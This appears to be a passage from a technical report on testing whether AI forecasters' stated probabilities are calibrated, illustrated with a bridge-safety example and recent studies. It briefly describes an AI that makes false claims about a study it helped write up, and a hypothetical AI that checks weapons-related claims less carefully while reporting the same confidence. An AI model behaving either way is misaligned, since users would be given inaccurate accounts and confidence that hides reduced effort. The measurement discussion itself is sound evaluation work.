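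de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his 2025 judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings he cites are public: in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputes how much the ForecastBench result means in *Not So Fast*. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the company objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or merely combine market prices. A user can take a calibrated probability at face value whether or not it came from market prices. But the objection matters for questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular bridge has a defect.

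A model that forecasts as well as skilled people isn't necessarily calibrated, either. These comparisons rank forecasters by overall scores, which depend on both calibration and how informative the forecasts are. Suppose half of all claims are true. A calibrated forecaster who reports only 80% and 20% has a Brier score of 0.16. So does an overconfident forecaster who reports only 100% and 0% and is right 84% of the time. The two would tie on a leaderboard, though a reliability diagram would show that the second is overconfident.

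The results also apply to complete systems, not to the language models inside them. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Asking one of those models the same question in a chat window is a different procedure, and its calibration needs to be tested separately.

### Three kinds of change

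A calibrated AI can become miscalibrated without changing, if the cases it assesses differ from those in the test. The simplest example is a change in the base rate.

Suppose testers give an AI 1,000 claims, half of them true. It reports 80% for 100 claims, and 80 of those are true, so its 80% reports are calibrated. Those 100 claims include 16% of the true claims (80 of 500) and 4% of the false ones (20 of 500). People then use the AI on another 1,000 claims, of which only 100 are true. If it still reports 80% for 16% of true claims and 4% of false ones, it will do so for 16 true claims and 36 false ones. Only 16 of these 52 claims are true, so the right probability is about 31%.

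The general correction uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

correct odds = reported odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

In the example, the reported odds are 4, the old base-rate odds are 1 and the new ones are 1/9. The correct odds are 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

Small probabilities can shift enough to change a decision. Suppose an AI was calibrated in a region where 10% of bridges are dangerous, and a board uses it in a region where 20% are. A reported 4% should then be 8.6%. If the board's threshold for closing a bridge is 5%, it would leave this one open when it should close it.

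This correction assumes that dangerous bridges look the same in both regions, and that sound bridges do too. Often the regions instead have different mixes of bridge types. Suppose the AI reports a 4% chance of danger for equal numbers of steel and concrete bridges. If 2% of the steel bridges and 6% of the concrete ones are dangerous, the reports are right on average. But in a county where concrete bridges make up 90% of those given a 4% report, 5.6% of the bridges with that report are dangerous, and the board should close them all if it knows nothing else.

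Multicalibration protects against this kind of change if material is among the listed groups. The AI would then report 2% for the steel bridges and 6% for the concrete ones, and both figures would still be right in the new county. Applying the base-rate correction as well would be a mistake, since the county has a higher share of dangerous bridges only because it has more concrete ones, and the AI's probabilities already reflect that.

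A third possibility is that the same evidence comes to mean something different. If a road authority switches to a more corrosive salt, hairline cracks that used to be harmless may become dangerous. An adjustment based only on old records cannot account for this change.

| What changes | What stays the same | What can correct the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often true and false claims get each report | The odds formula, if the user knows both base rates |
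| Inputs, such as the mix of bridges | The share of true claims among cases that look alike | Multicalibration for the relevant groups, or recalibration on past cases weighted to match the new mix |
| Relation between evidence and truth | Possibly nothing | Recalibration on new outcomes |

Recalibrating on new outcomes can make the probabilities right on average again, but it can't restore the AI's ability to tell dangerous bridges from sound ones. If hairline cracks now matter and the AI doesn't use them, someone has to improve the AI or give it better evidence. Multicalibration protects against changes in the mix of groups that developers tested, but not against kinds of case missing from the test.

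Several changes can happen at once, and the user may not know which. If outcomes arrive quickly, she can compare them with the reported probabilities and notice a problem. A board that learns about a defect only years later may have to rely on the old calibration long after it stops being accurate.

### The same questions with more documents

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, varied the documents available to models while keeping the questions and their correct answers the same. He wrote a collection like one an investment firm might hold, including credit memos, committee minutes and rules about permitted investments. Six models searched a folder of these documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. The folder contained only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition and the whole collection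 in the cluttered condition.

Five of the models also answered a simpler quiz on reading values from charts. The table gives each model's average stated confidence, followed by the share of its answers that Sánchez's grading program marked correct. The document averages combine his results for separate confidence bands.

| Model | Chart quiz | Clean folder | Cluttered folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% / 97.1% | 98.5% / 82.9% | 97.7% / 78.9% |
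| Fable 5 | 89.3% / 97.1% | 91.8% / 89.4% | 88.2% / 80.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Not tested | 91.5% / 89.4% | 88.9% / 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% / 96.1% | 92.4% / 87.0% | 85.1% / 74.0% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% / 95.1% | 95.6% / 82.9% | 94.5% / 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% / 84.3% | 99.9% / 85.2% | 93.8% / 72.8% |

GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was about 98% in all three tests. That almost exactly matched its accuracy on the charts, but was about 16 points too high for the clean folder and 19 points too high for the cluttered one. Someone who had tested it only on charts would have been badly misled about its document searches. All six models were more overconfident with the cluttered folder than with the clean one, by 3 to 8 points.

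The results for answers with a confidence of at least 90% are more varied. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% and was right about 82% of the time in both conditions. Fable 5 went from almost perfect calibration to being overconfident by 4.6 points. Qwen3.8-Max's stated confidence stayed within a point of its share of correct answers in both conditions because it put fewer answers in the band, 76 instead of 105. A user could have taken those figures at face value, but not the ones between 80% and 89%, where Qwen3.8-Max was right in only 19 of 37 cases.

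A large, steady error can be easier to correct than a small one that changes. Recalibrating GPT-5.6-sol on the clean folder would lower its 98% confidence to 83%, which would be only about two points too high for the same band in the cluttered folder. But nearly all its answers would then have a confidence of 83%, so that figure would not help anyone decide which ones to check. For Fable 5, whose calibration changed between folders, a developer could test clean and cluttered folders as separate groups, but the chatbot would then need to recognise which kind of folder it had.

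The study is small, so the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy in one condition extends about 7 or 8 points either way. Asking the same question three times also adds less evidence than asking three different questions. Sánchez later found that two of the 41 questions were faulty. Without them, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

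The grading program also marked some right answers wrong because it checked for particular wordings. It could reject "$8.4M" if the listed answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting equivalent dates, abbreviations and company names changed 46 answers from wrong to right, so the models were probably less overconfident than they appear in the table. With the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers in the cluttered condition had a stated confidence of at least 80%. In a provisional regrading, about 50% still did.

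The models got no credit for declining to answer, and some had to answer when their search budget ran out. In the cluttered condition, this happened for 55% of Fable 5's answers and 20% of GPT-5.6-sol's. An AI fact-finder that could keep searching, or report that the evidence was insufficient, might do better. The table omits 14 answers in the cluttered condition that had no confidence figure, all of which were marked wrong.

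Confidence in a model's answer doesn't extend to everything the model writes around it. While helping Sánchez prepare his paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results but made three false claims about how the study worked. This single incident doesn't show how common such errors are, but a calibration test that graded only the figures in the tables would have missed the false claims.

### Conditional forecasts

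People making a decision often need answers to conditional questions, which ask what would happen if they chose a particular option. The bridge board, for example, wants the probability that a bridge will collapse if it stays open. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts, but the institute is still working on a benchmark for them. For now, the main evidence of their quality is a good record on ordinary questions, and the earlier test suggests that performance on those doesn't fully carry over.

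A conditional forecast can be calibrated and still mislead the board. Inspectors tend to leave open the bridges that look safe, so few of the bridges that stay open collapse. If the AI doesn't know what the inspectors saw, it may correctly report that 1% of bridges like this one collapse when they stay open. But if the board overruled the inspectors and kept a cracked bridge open, the risk could be much higher. The board needs a causal forecast, which estimates the effect of its own choice. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy could help a party win an election and then continue after its victory, even though the party didn't cause it.

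One approach is to account for other factors that might affect both the choice and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which would be an absurd number to ask of a person, but an AI just needs more computing. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

The calibration of causal forecasts is difficult to study because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to get around this. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times, then compare the AI's causal forecasts with the actual frequencies. This would measure calibration directly, but it would not show how well the results carry over from a game with fixed rules to bridges or elections.

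### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures.

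A single surprise of this kind proves little about the forecasters' calibration. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of 20 independent events, one should happen on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Critics can then point to the event that happened and ignore the 19 that didn't. The surprise does count in favour of a rival who gave the event 50% beforehand, ten times the forecasters' probability, but it counts for much less if the rival came forward only afterwards.

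Repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single miss. Suppose a forecaster predicts when AI will reach each of ten milestones, and considers each date equally likely to be too early or too late. If the forecasts are calibrated and the milestones are independent, the chance that AI reaches all ten before the predicted dates is 1 in 1,024.

However, milestones in AI are not independent. One better training method could lead to advances in mathematics, programming and biology within the same year, so all ten forecasts might be wrong for a single reason. Misses in separate years are more convincing evidence of poor calibration, especially if the forecasters had time to learn from the earlier ones. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, found that AI programming agents had improved faster over the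 previous three to five months than it had expected, and revised its estimates.

Some experts don't think there is a special problem with forecasts about AI. Settling the matter would require collecting all the forecasts made before the outcomes were known, not just the failures. If forecasters do tend to underestimate AI progress, users could correct for this by shifting probabilities towards faster progress. But that assumes forecasters will keep making the same mistake. The correction would backfire if they had already adjusted, or if progress slowed, for instance because of a shortage of computing power.

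An AI fact-finder's training data ends before the newest results, which may add to the problem on questions about AI. A model that can't look up recent work may judge a claim about AI's abilities by what AI could do a year ago. Searching the web helps, but the model still has to give enough weight to what it finds.

### Changes caused by the users and the developer

People choose which claims to ask an AI fact-finder about, and a journalist is more likely to check one that sounds wrong. If half the claims in the calibration test were true but only a tenth of those she checks are, a report of 80% may mean 31%, as in the earlier example. Conversely, if a bridge board consults the AI only about bridges its inspectors are worried about, and the AI doesn't know about their concerns, its reported probabilities will be too low.

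The right correction depends on why the user asked. If the AI can see the evidence that made the journalist suspicious, its stated probability may already reflect that evidence, and correcting for the base rate would then count it twice. The most reliable solution is to test calibration on the questions people choose to submit.

Users can also choose which of the AI's answers to report. Suppose a contractor who wants a bridge to stay open asks the AI about the risk five times and sends the board the lowest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the lowest of five will be too low on average whenever the estimates vary. The board can prevent this by fixing the number of queries in advance and averaging all the results.

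Calibration can also change when developers update a model. In ConfidenceBench, the Brier score improved with each new version of Claude Sonnet, from 0.251 for Sonnet 4 to 0.183 for 4.5 and 0.145 for 4.6. But Claude Opus's ECE rose from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.141 in 4.5, before falling to 0.069 in 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, had by far the worst calibration of the 15. A higher version number therefore doesn't reliably indicate better calibration. A correction that lowers an overconfident model's probabilities would also worsen calibration if applied to an underconfident replacement, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on this benchmark.

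A calibration test could also mislead users if an AI puts more effort into some kinds of question than others. Suppose an AI checks claims carefully in an ordinary quiz and is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If it checks claims about, say, a weapons programme less thoroughly but still reports 90%, the quiz result won't show how often it is right about those claims.

Testers could treat the stated purpose of a question as another group in multicalibration, but only if they think of the purposes that matter. To look for differences, they can give the AI the same claims, with known answers, under several descriptions of who is asking and why. For a bridge board, they should take some of the test claims from old inspections and format them like the board's real requests, so the AI has no obvious way to tell which bridges the engineers have already examined.

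## How much evidence does it take to show calibration?

Showing that a single reported probability is right can take hundreds of cases with known outcomes, and for a very small probability it takes thousands. Suppose an AI reports 90% for many claims, and testers want to know the share that are true to within two percentage points. If they check n claims, chance gives the observed share a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With p near 0.9, they need

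n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865.

A standard that covered ten confidence levels in each of twenty separate groups would require 200 such tests, or about 173,000 cases. That total is optimistic because each test of 50% reports needs 2,401 cases. About ten of the 200 intervals would also miss the true share by chance. To be 95% confident that all 200 contain it, testers would need about 3,000 cases per test even at the 90% level, or roughly 600,000 in total.

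### Rare and grave claims

If the true risk of an event is r, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a risk of r or more with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%. For r = 0.1%, that takes about 3,000 cases with no events. If one event occurs, they need about 4,700 cases.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used this calculation to audit an AI judge that screened sets of related forecasting questions. They reviewed 50 sets of each of three kinds that the judge had approved and found no errors, but the judge's error rate for any one kind could still be as high as 5.8%. Pooling all 150 sets lowered this limit to 2.0%, but only for a population where the three kinds are equally common.

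Confirming a reported probability of one in a million would take three million cases. For many grave claims, such as that a new type of reactor will melt down, far fewer similar cases exist. A user can then rely only on the upper limit that the record supports. If an AI has reported 0.1% or less for 300 claims and all of them were false, the record supports a risk below 1%, which isn't enough for someone whose decision threshold is 0.1%.

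Breaking a claim into parts can reduce the number of cases needed to support it. If a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, 300 cases for each could show that each fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a risk below 0.01%, which would take 30,000 cases to show directly. But this assumes the failures are independent. If a flood can disable both safeguards, so that the second fails half the time when the first does, the risk could be as high as 0.5%.

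### Testing what the decision needs

The bridge board only needs to know whether fewer than 5% of the bridges its AI rates at 2% are dangerous. Estimating the share to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 inspections, but showing that it is below 5% can take 260. The AI passes if no more than 7 of the 260 bridges turn out to be dangerous. An AI whose 2% is correct would pass 85% of the time, and one whose true share was 5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. A pass would also be enough for the footbridge council, whose threshold is higher, but not for a user with a threshold of 1%.

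Reports close to the threshold are much harder to test. If a report of 4% is correct, showing that the true share is below 5% would take about 2,700 bridges. However, mistakes near the threshold do little harm. In the earlier example, a true share of 6% cost the board only 0.20 per bridge. Testers can therefore accept some doubt there and use their inspections to rule out larger errors.

Pooling groups is reasonable if testers expect the AI to make similar errors in all of them, or if users can't tell the groups apart. A pooled result can't show that the AI is calibrated in each group, because opposite errors in different groups may cancel. Testers should choose the pools before they see the outcomes. Otherwise they could keep regrouping until the AI looked calibrated.

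### Why a perfect forecaster has a calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of gaps between reported probabilities and observed frequencies, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose an AI reports 70% for 50 claims, and 70% is the right probability. The share of claims that turn out to be true has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and its average distance from 70% is about 0.8 times that, or 5.2 points. The AI's measured ECE is therefore about 0.05 on average, although its true error is zero.

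A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered 200 questions, with stated probabilities spread evenly over ten bins, would have an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07 from chance alone. The best models on ConfidenceBench, a test of the same size, had ECEs of 0.067 to 0.086. Their probabilities were probably less evenly spread, which would lower the error due to chance, but some of their measured error may still be noise.

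Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a bin of 50 claims of which 70% should be true, an AI that reports 90% has an average measured gap of 20 points, which is correct, but one that reports 75% has an average measured gap of 6.6 points instead of 5. If a developer completely removed that five-point error, the measured gap would fall by an average of only 1.4 points.

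Wider bins reduce noise because each contains more cases, but they can hide errors that cancel within a bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives the number of bins that best balances the two problems. Even with that number, its upper bound on the total bias shrinks only in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

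### Estimators and significance tests

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bins of equal width. Other methods subtract an estimate of the chance error or replace the bins with a smooth curve.

To avoid inflating the error estimate, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the data, fit a correction to the AI's reports on one part, and measure how much error it removes on the rest. A correction that only fits noise won't help on the new cases, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true error. They compared 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true errors. Most estimators that used the same data for both steps overestimated the ECE in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE was more accurate than the smoothed estimators,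 but ordinary binning with equal numbers of cases in each bin did about as well as V-ECE. Most of the classifiers were already well calibrated, and none was a language model.

A high V-ECE is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may be an underestimate. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists, so anyone certifying an AI should report a range instead of a single figure.

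To test whether a measured ECE could be due to chance, testers can assume the AI's stated probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes from them many times and see how large the ECE usually is. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives a chance level of 0.20 for one group of 25 items, so an ECE of 0.15 in that group would be no evidence of miscalibration.

Passing a small test is not evidence of calibration, because miscalibrated probabilities often pass too. If an AI reports 50 claims at 70% and the true share is 80%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. A standard should instead set a tolerance for calibration error and require the whole confidence interval to fall within it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which used 47 questions, reported an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.050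 for one setting, with a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs. With so few questions and so much variation, the low average is weak evidence of good calibration.

### Which guarantees can be tested?

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure actionable if a low value limits how much decision makers can lose, and testable if a sample of cases is enough to estimate it. ECE is actionable, but it is not testable without bins. The same is true of calibration decision loss (CDL), the largest avoidable loss over all decisions.

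An AI may never give the same number twice, which makes its calibration hard to check. If it reports 41.07% for one claim and 41.08% for another, each figure has only one outcome to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether either is right. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated AI whose reports are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Its true CDL is zero, but the CDL calculated from a sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample, because with hindsight a user could have chosen the ideal action for each unique report.

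Gopalan and colleagues showed in November 2025 that the user can solve this problem by limiting which corrections she compares her results against. A finite sample is enough to estimate the loss if a correction must keep the reports in the same order, but no finite sample is enough if it can be any function that changes no faster than the reports themselves. Allowing only order-preserving corrections can miss a loss if the AI ranks cases wrongly, for example if claims reported at 60% are true less often than those reported at 40%.

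In May 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues instead had the user round each reported probability to a grid before deciding, so that many cases share the same value. With this rounding, their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, covers every possible correction. Its estimation error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of cases, and they prove that no such measure can do much better. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, that is both testable and actionable.

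These general guarantees can be loose when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If the soft-binned loss is 0.01, a user who rounds appropriately has a swap regret of at most 0.04 on a scale where the best and worst results differ by 1. The board's costs run from 0 to 19, so the guarantee would only limit its swap regret to 0.76 per bridge, nearly the cost of a needless closure. The board would learn more by testing the 2% reports directly against its threshold.

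### Repeated and related questions

All these calculations assume independent cases. If every pair of n answers has correlation ρ, the n answers are equivalent to only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. However large n is, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the formula to repeated samples from language models.

Suppose testers ask each question three times, and the correlation between being right on one attempt and on another is 0.8. The three answers then provide as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones, so matching 865 independent cases takes about 750 different questions and 2,250 answers. Correlation between different questions can reduce the evidence even more. If 1,000 forecasts about companies all depend on the same economy, a correlation of just 0.05 between them means they provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent forecasts. *ForecastBench*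 (2024) acknowledges that its significance tests ignore such correlations and might overstate confidence in its results, although the variety of its questions makes this less of a concern.

Testers can allow for correlation by resampling whole clusters when they calculate a confidence interval. *Blind Spots* (2026), for instance, resampled tasks instead of individual attempts at them. For political forecasts, a cluster might be all the questions about one election.

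### Wrong outcomes

Errors in the recorded outcomes can make a calibrated AI look miscalibrated. If a is the chance that an inspector reports a defect in a sound bridge, and b is the chance that he finds a real one, then

recorded share = a + (b − a) × true share.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this formula for errors that depend only on the truth, not on the AI's report. Suppose the AI is perfectly calibrated, a is 5%, and b is 90%.

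| AI's report and true share | Share recorded as dangerous |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 98% | 88.3% |

The AI's probabilities appear too extreme at both the high and low ends. Checking more bridges would only make the testers more confident in the wrong calibration curve. The recorded share can't fall below 5%, so the board would close every bridge if the developer recalibrated the AI to these records.

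Testers who know both error rates can reverse the formula, but for small probabilities they need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, a recorded 6.7% would mean that 0.8% of the bridges were dangerous. If the rate were 4%, the same record would mean that 3.1% were. Even with the right rates, estimating the 2% this way takes more than four times as many bridges as it would with perfect inspections.

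Hanada and Futami show how to estimate the error rates without knowing the truth, by having several people judge the same cases. Three judges are enough if they are better than chance and their errors are independent. Under the same conditions, two are enough if the cases fall into two groups with different shares of true claims. But if all the inspectors overlook the same hidden corrosion, their agreement will make them seem more accurate than they are.

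*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* recommends a check that takes less work: someone relabels a sample, then sees whether the results change after dropping the cases where the two labels disagree. This could have exposed graders like the one in Sánchez's document study, which rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The remaining cases may be unusually easy, though, so good calibration on them isn't enough to justify a certificate.

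### Missing outcomes

Testers can be misled if they count only settled forecasts when some outcomes take longer to learn than others. Suppose an AI forecasts whether each of 1,000 bridges will fail within ten years. After one year, the only settled forecasts are for bridges that have failed, so the failure rate among those bridges is 100%. The testers have to wait ten years for the full result, or ask for one-year forecasts as well.

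Outcomes may also be known only where someone acted. If engineers inspect the inside of a bridge only after the board closes it, nobody learns whether the bridges reported at 2%, which stay open, were safe, and those are the reports the board most needs to check. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias, which arises because doctors order a definitive test for only some patients.

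Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model to see when missing outcomes make calibration look wrong. The model still looked calibrated when the chance of seeing an outcome depended only on information it had used, but not when that chance depended on the outcome itself. In one simulation, testers saw every negative outcome but only half the positive ones. Among cases given a 50% chance of being positive, only a third of the visible outcomes would then be positive.

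Their remedy is to decide some cases at random. A hospital whose model advises against unnecessary tests could withhold a random 5% of the alerts and count each of those cases 20 times. The board could inspect a random 5% of the bridges it leaves open. Getting the 260 inspections it needs for its 2% reports would take 5,200 bridges with that report, or a higher inspection rate.

Without random checks or further assumptions, the data give only a range for the share of claims that are true. Suppose outcomes are known for 60% of an AI's claims at one probability level, and 20% of those claims are true. The overall share is 12% if all the remaining claims are false and 52% if they are all true. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives such ranges for extreme losses and suggests collecting further outcomes where they would narrow the range most for their cost.

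### Substitutes for the truth

Some outcomes never become known. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions determine whether doctors can observe a patient's neurological recovery. For patients whose recovery could not be observed, the researchers used experts' guesses about what would have happened, and evaluated these patients separately from those with certain outcomes.

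An expert panel can show whether an AI agrees with experts, but an AI that matches them will also repeat any mistake they share. If the experts are unsure, testers should keep their probabilities instead of rounding them to "true" or "false". Suppose a panel gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true. Rounding them all to "true" would make an AI that also reports 70% look 30 points too low. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error* (2026) simulated a model that matched such probabilistic labels exactly, and the model's ordinary ECE stayed near 0.115 with either 500 or 10,000 cases.

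Testing an AI on questions whose answers are known to the testers but hidden from the AI measures its calibration only on similar questions. Testers often use past events to evaluate forecasting, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the supposed forecast date can leak into the test in many ways. An AI may then look like an excellent forecaster because it has already read the result.

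A short-term proxy replaces a distant outcome with one that arrives sooner, such as crack growth this year instead of collapse within twenty years. Suppose 30% of bridges with growing cracks eventually collapse, and 1% of the others do. A calibrated 10% chance of crack growth implies a 3.9% chance of collapse. Testing the crack forecasts can't reveal an error in the 30% figure. If it should have been 50%, the chance of collapse is 5.9%, and the board should close the bridge.

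Coherence checks can prove that an AI is miscalibrated before any outcomes are known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed several for models whose answers people can't verify, including checking that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 100%. If an AI's probabilities for a set of claims and for their negations sum to 110% on average, at least one of the two sets must be off by five points or more on average.

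Passing the check proves very little, because an AI that gives 90% to every claim and 10% to every negation always passes. A conflict over a single claim doesn't prove miscalibration either. The AI might consider a bridge's age when asked whether it is dangerous and its location when asked whether it is safe. Both sets of reports could be calibrated, just as the two forecasters were calibrated even though they disagreed about every bridge.

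In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models evidence such as an inspection log and compared the probability they gave directly for an event with the one implied by their separate answers about its possible causes. The two figures differed by less than two points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but several other models had larger conflicts that persisted when he reworded the questions. In every model, larger conflicts correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). A conflict is therefore a useful sign that an answer needs checking, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

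Making conflicting forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues imagine an AI that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Both can't be right, because every win by five or more is also a win by at least one. Changing both to 45% makes them consistent, but makes the first less accurate if 40% was right. In their tests on real forecasts, a language model without special training removed every conflict but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them improved the score by 9.3%, but training and evaluating it both required questions with known outcomes.

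## What changes when the person deciding has knowledge of their own?

A calibrated report can be wrong for anyone who knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI reports a 30% chance of a dangerous defect for each of 400 bridges, and 120 of them (30%) have one. An inspector then visits all the bridges and hears a creak at 100 of them.

| | Bridges | Dangerous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creak | 100 | 90 | 90% |
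| No creak | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All | 400 | 120 | 30% |

The reports are calibrated, but once the inspector has listened, 30% is the wrong probability for every bridge. The footbridge council has a decision threshold of 20%, so if it relied on the reports alone, it would close all 400 bridges and lose 280 units on needless closures. If it closed only the creaking ones, it would lose 10 units on needless closures and 120 on the 30 defects it missed, for a total of 130. The bridge board has a threshold of 5%, so it would close every bridge with or without the inspector's help.

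The guarantee that nobody can do better than trust calibrated reports covers only users who know nothing else of relevance. A user with knowledge of her own needs a stronger condition before she defers to the AI:

P(Y = 1 | report = p, user knows k) = p

for every report p and everything k that she might know. Calibration only requires this to hold on average over k. The stronger condition can still hold for a well-informed user if her knowledge adds nothing to the report. An inspector who knows only the colour of a bridge's paint can take the 30% at face value.

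### Experts and gurus

Philosophers have studied this condition as part of a wider question about when to defer to someone else's opinion. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that a person treats an adviser as an "expert" if she adopts the adviser's probability as her own once she learns it. She then defers to both the adviser's information and the adviser's judgment, meaning how the adviser draws conclusions from that information. A good calibration record is evidence of good judgment, but it can't show that an AI has all the information its user has.

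Elga imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't believe the 5%, but he shouldn't ignore the forecaster either. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which Elga calls treating her as a "guru". If P is the user's probability, P′ the adviser's, and X the user's extra information, the two kinds of deference are

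- expert: P(claim | adviser has P′) = P′(claim)
- guru: P(claim | adviser has P′) = P′(claim | X).

With a language model, the inspector can mention the creak and ask again. But the new answer needs its own calibration test, because a model that interprets inspection records well may misinterpret a creak.

If she can't ask again, she can update the report herself using Bayes' theorem. Of the 120 dangerous bridges, 90 creak (75%), compared with 10 of the 280 sound ones (3.6%). A creak is therefore 21 times as common among dangerous bridges. A 30% report corresponds to odds of 3/7, and multiplying by 21 gives odds of 9, or a probability of 90%. For a silent bridge the multiplier is 7/27, which gives 10%. But she can only do this if she has records showing how often dangerous and sound bridges with a 30% report creak.

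Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster confidently predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. Likewise, if an AI reports a 1% chance of failure for a bridge that has visibly lost a support, the inspector should suspect the AI is wrong before she doubts what she sees.

### Calibrating to the user's confidence

People usually have only a rough sense of how strong their own evidence is. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study a user who has some confidence in a claim and then sees the AI's. They assume that a rational user follows a monotone policy. For example, if she would close a bridge given how confident she and the AI are that it is dangerous, she would also close it if either were more confident. They prove that in some cases every monotone policy falls short of the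 best policy, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the claim is true more often when the user is more confident.

Suppose an AI reports a 10% risk for concrete bridges and 15% for steel ones. A creak is a bad sign in a concrete bridge but means nothing in a steel one. The inspector doesn't know this, so she worries more about any bridge that creaks.

| AI's report | Dangerous if creaking | Dangerous if silent | All |
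|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (concrete) | 30 of 100 | 0 of 200 | 30 of 300 |
| 15% (steel) | 15 of 100 | 30 of 200 | 45 of 300 |

Both of the AI's reports, 10% and 15%, are right on average. The inspector's worry is also a useful guide, since 22.5% of the creaking bridges are dangerous and only 7.5% of the silent ones are. With the council's threshold of 20%, the best policy is to close the creaking bridges reported at 10% and leave open the creaking ones reported at 15%, at a cost of 250 units. But the inspector is unlikely to discover this policy, because it requires her to worry less when the AI reports a higher risk. The best monotone policy, meaning one without that reversal, is to close every creaking bridge, at a cost of 275 units.

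As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI within each level of the user's own confidence, which is multicalibration with those levels as the groups. The inspector would first tell the AI how worried she is. It would then report 30% for creaking concrete bridges, 0% for silent concrete ones and 15% for steel ones, and she could take these figures at face value.

This meets the deference condition only for the knowledge that her confidence level expresses. It also requires data on past outcomes at each confidence level, and a user who wants a particular answer could exaggerate her worry to get it.

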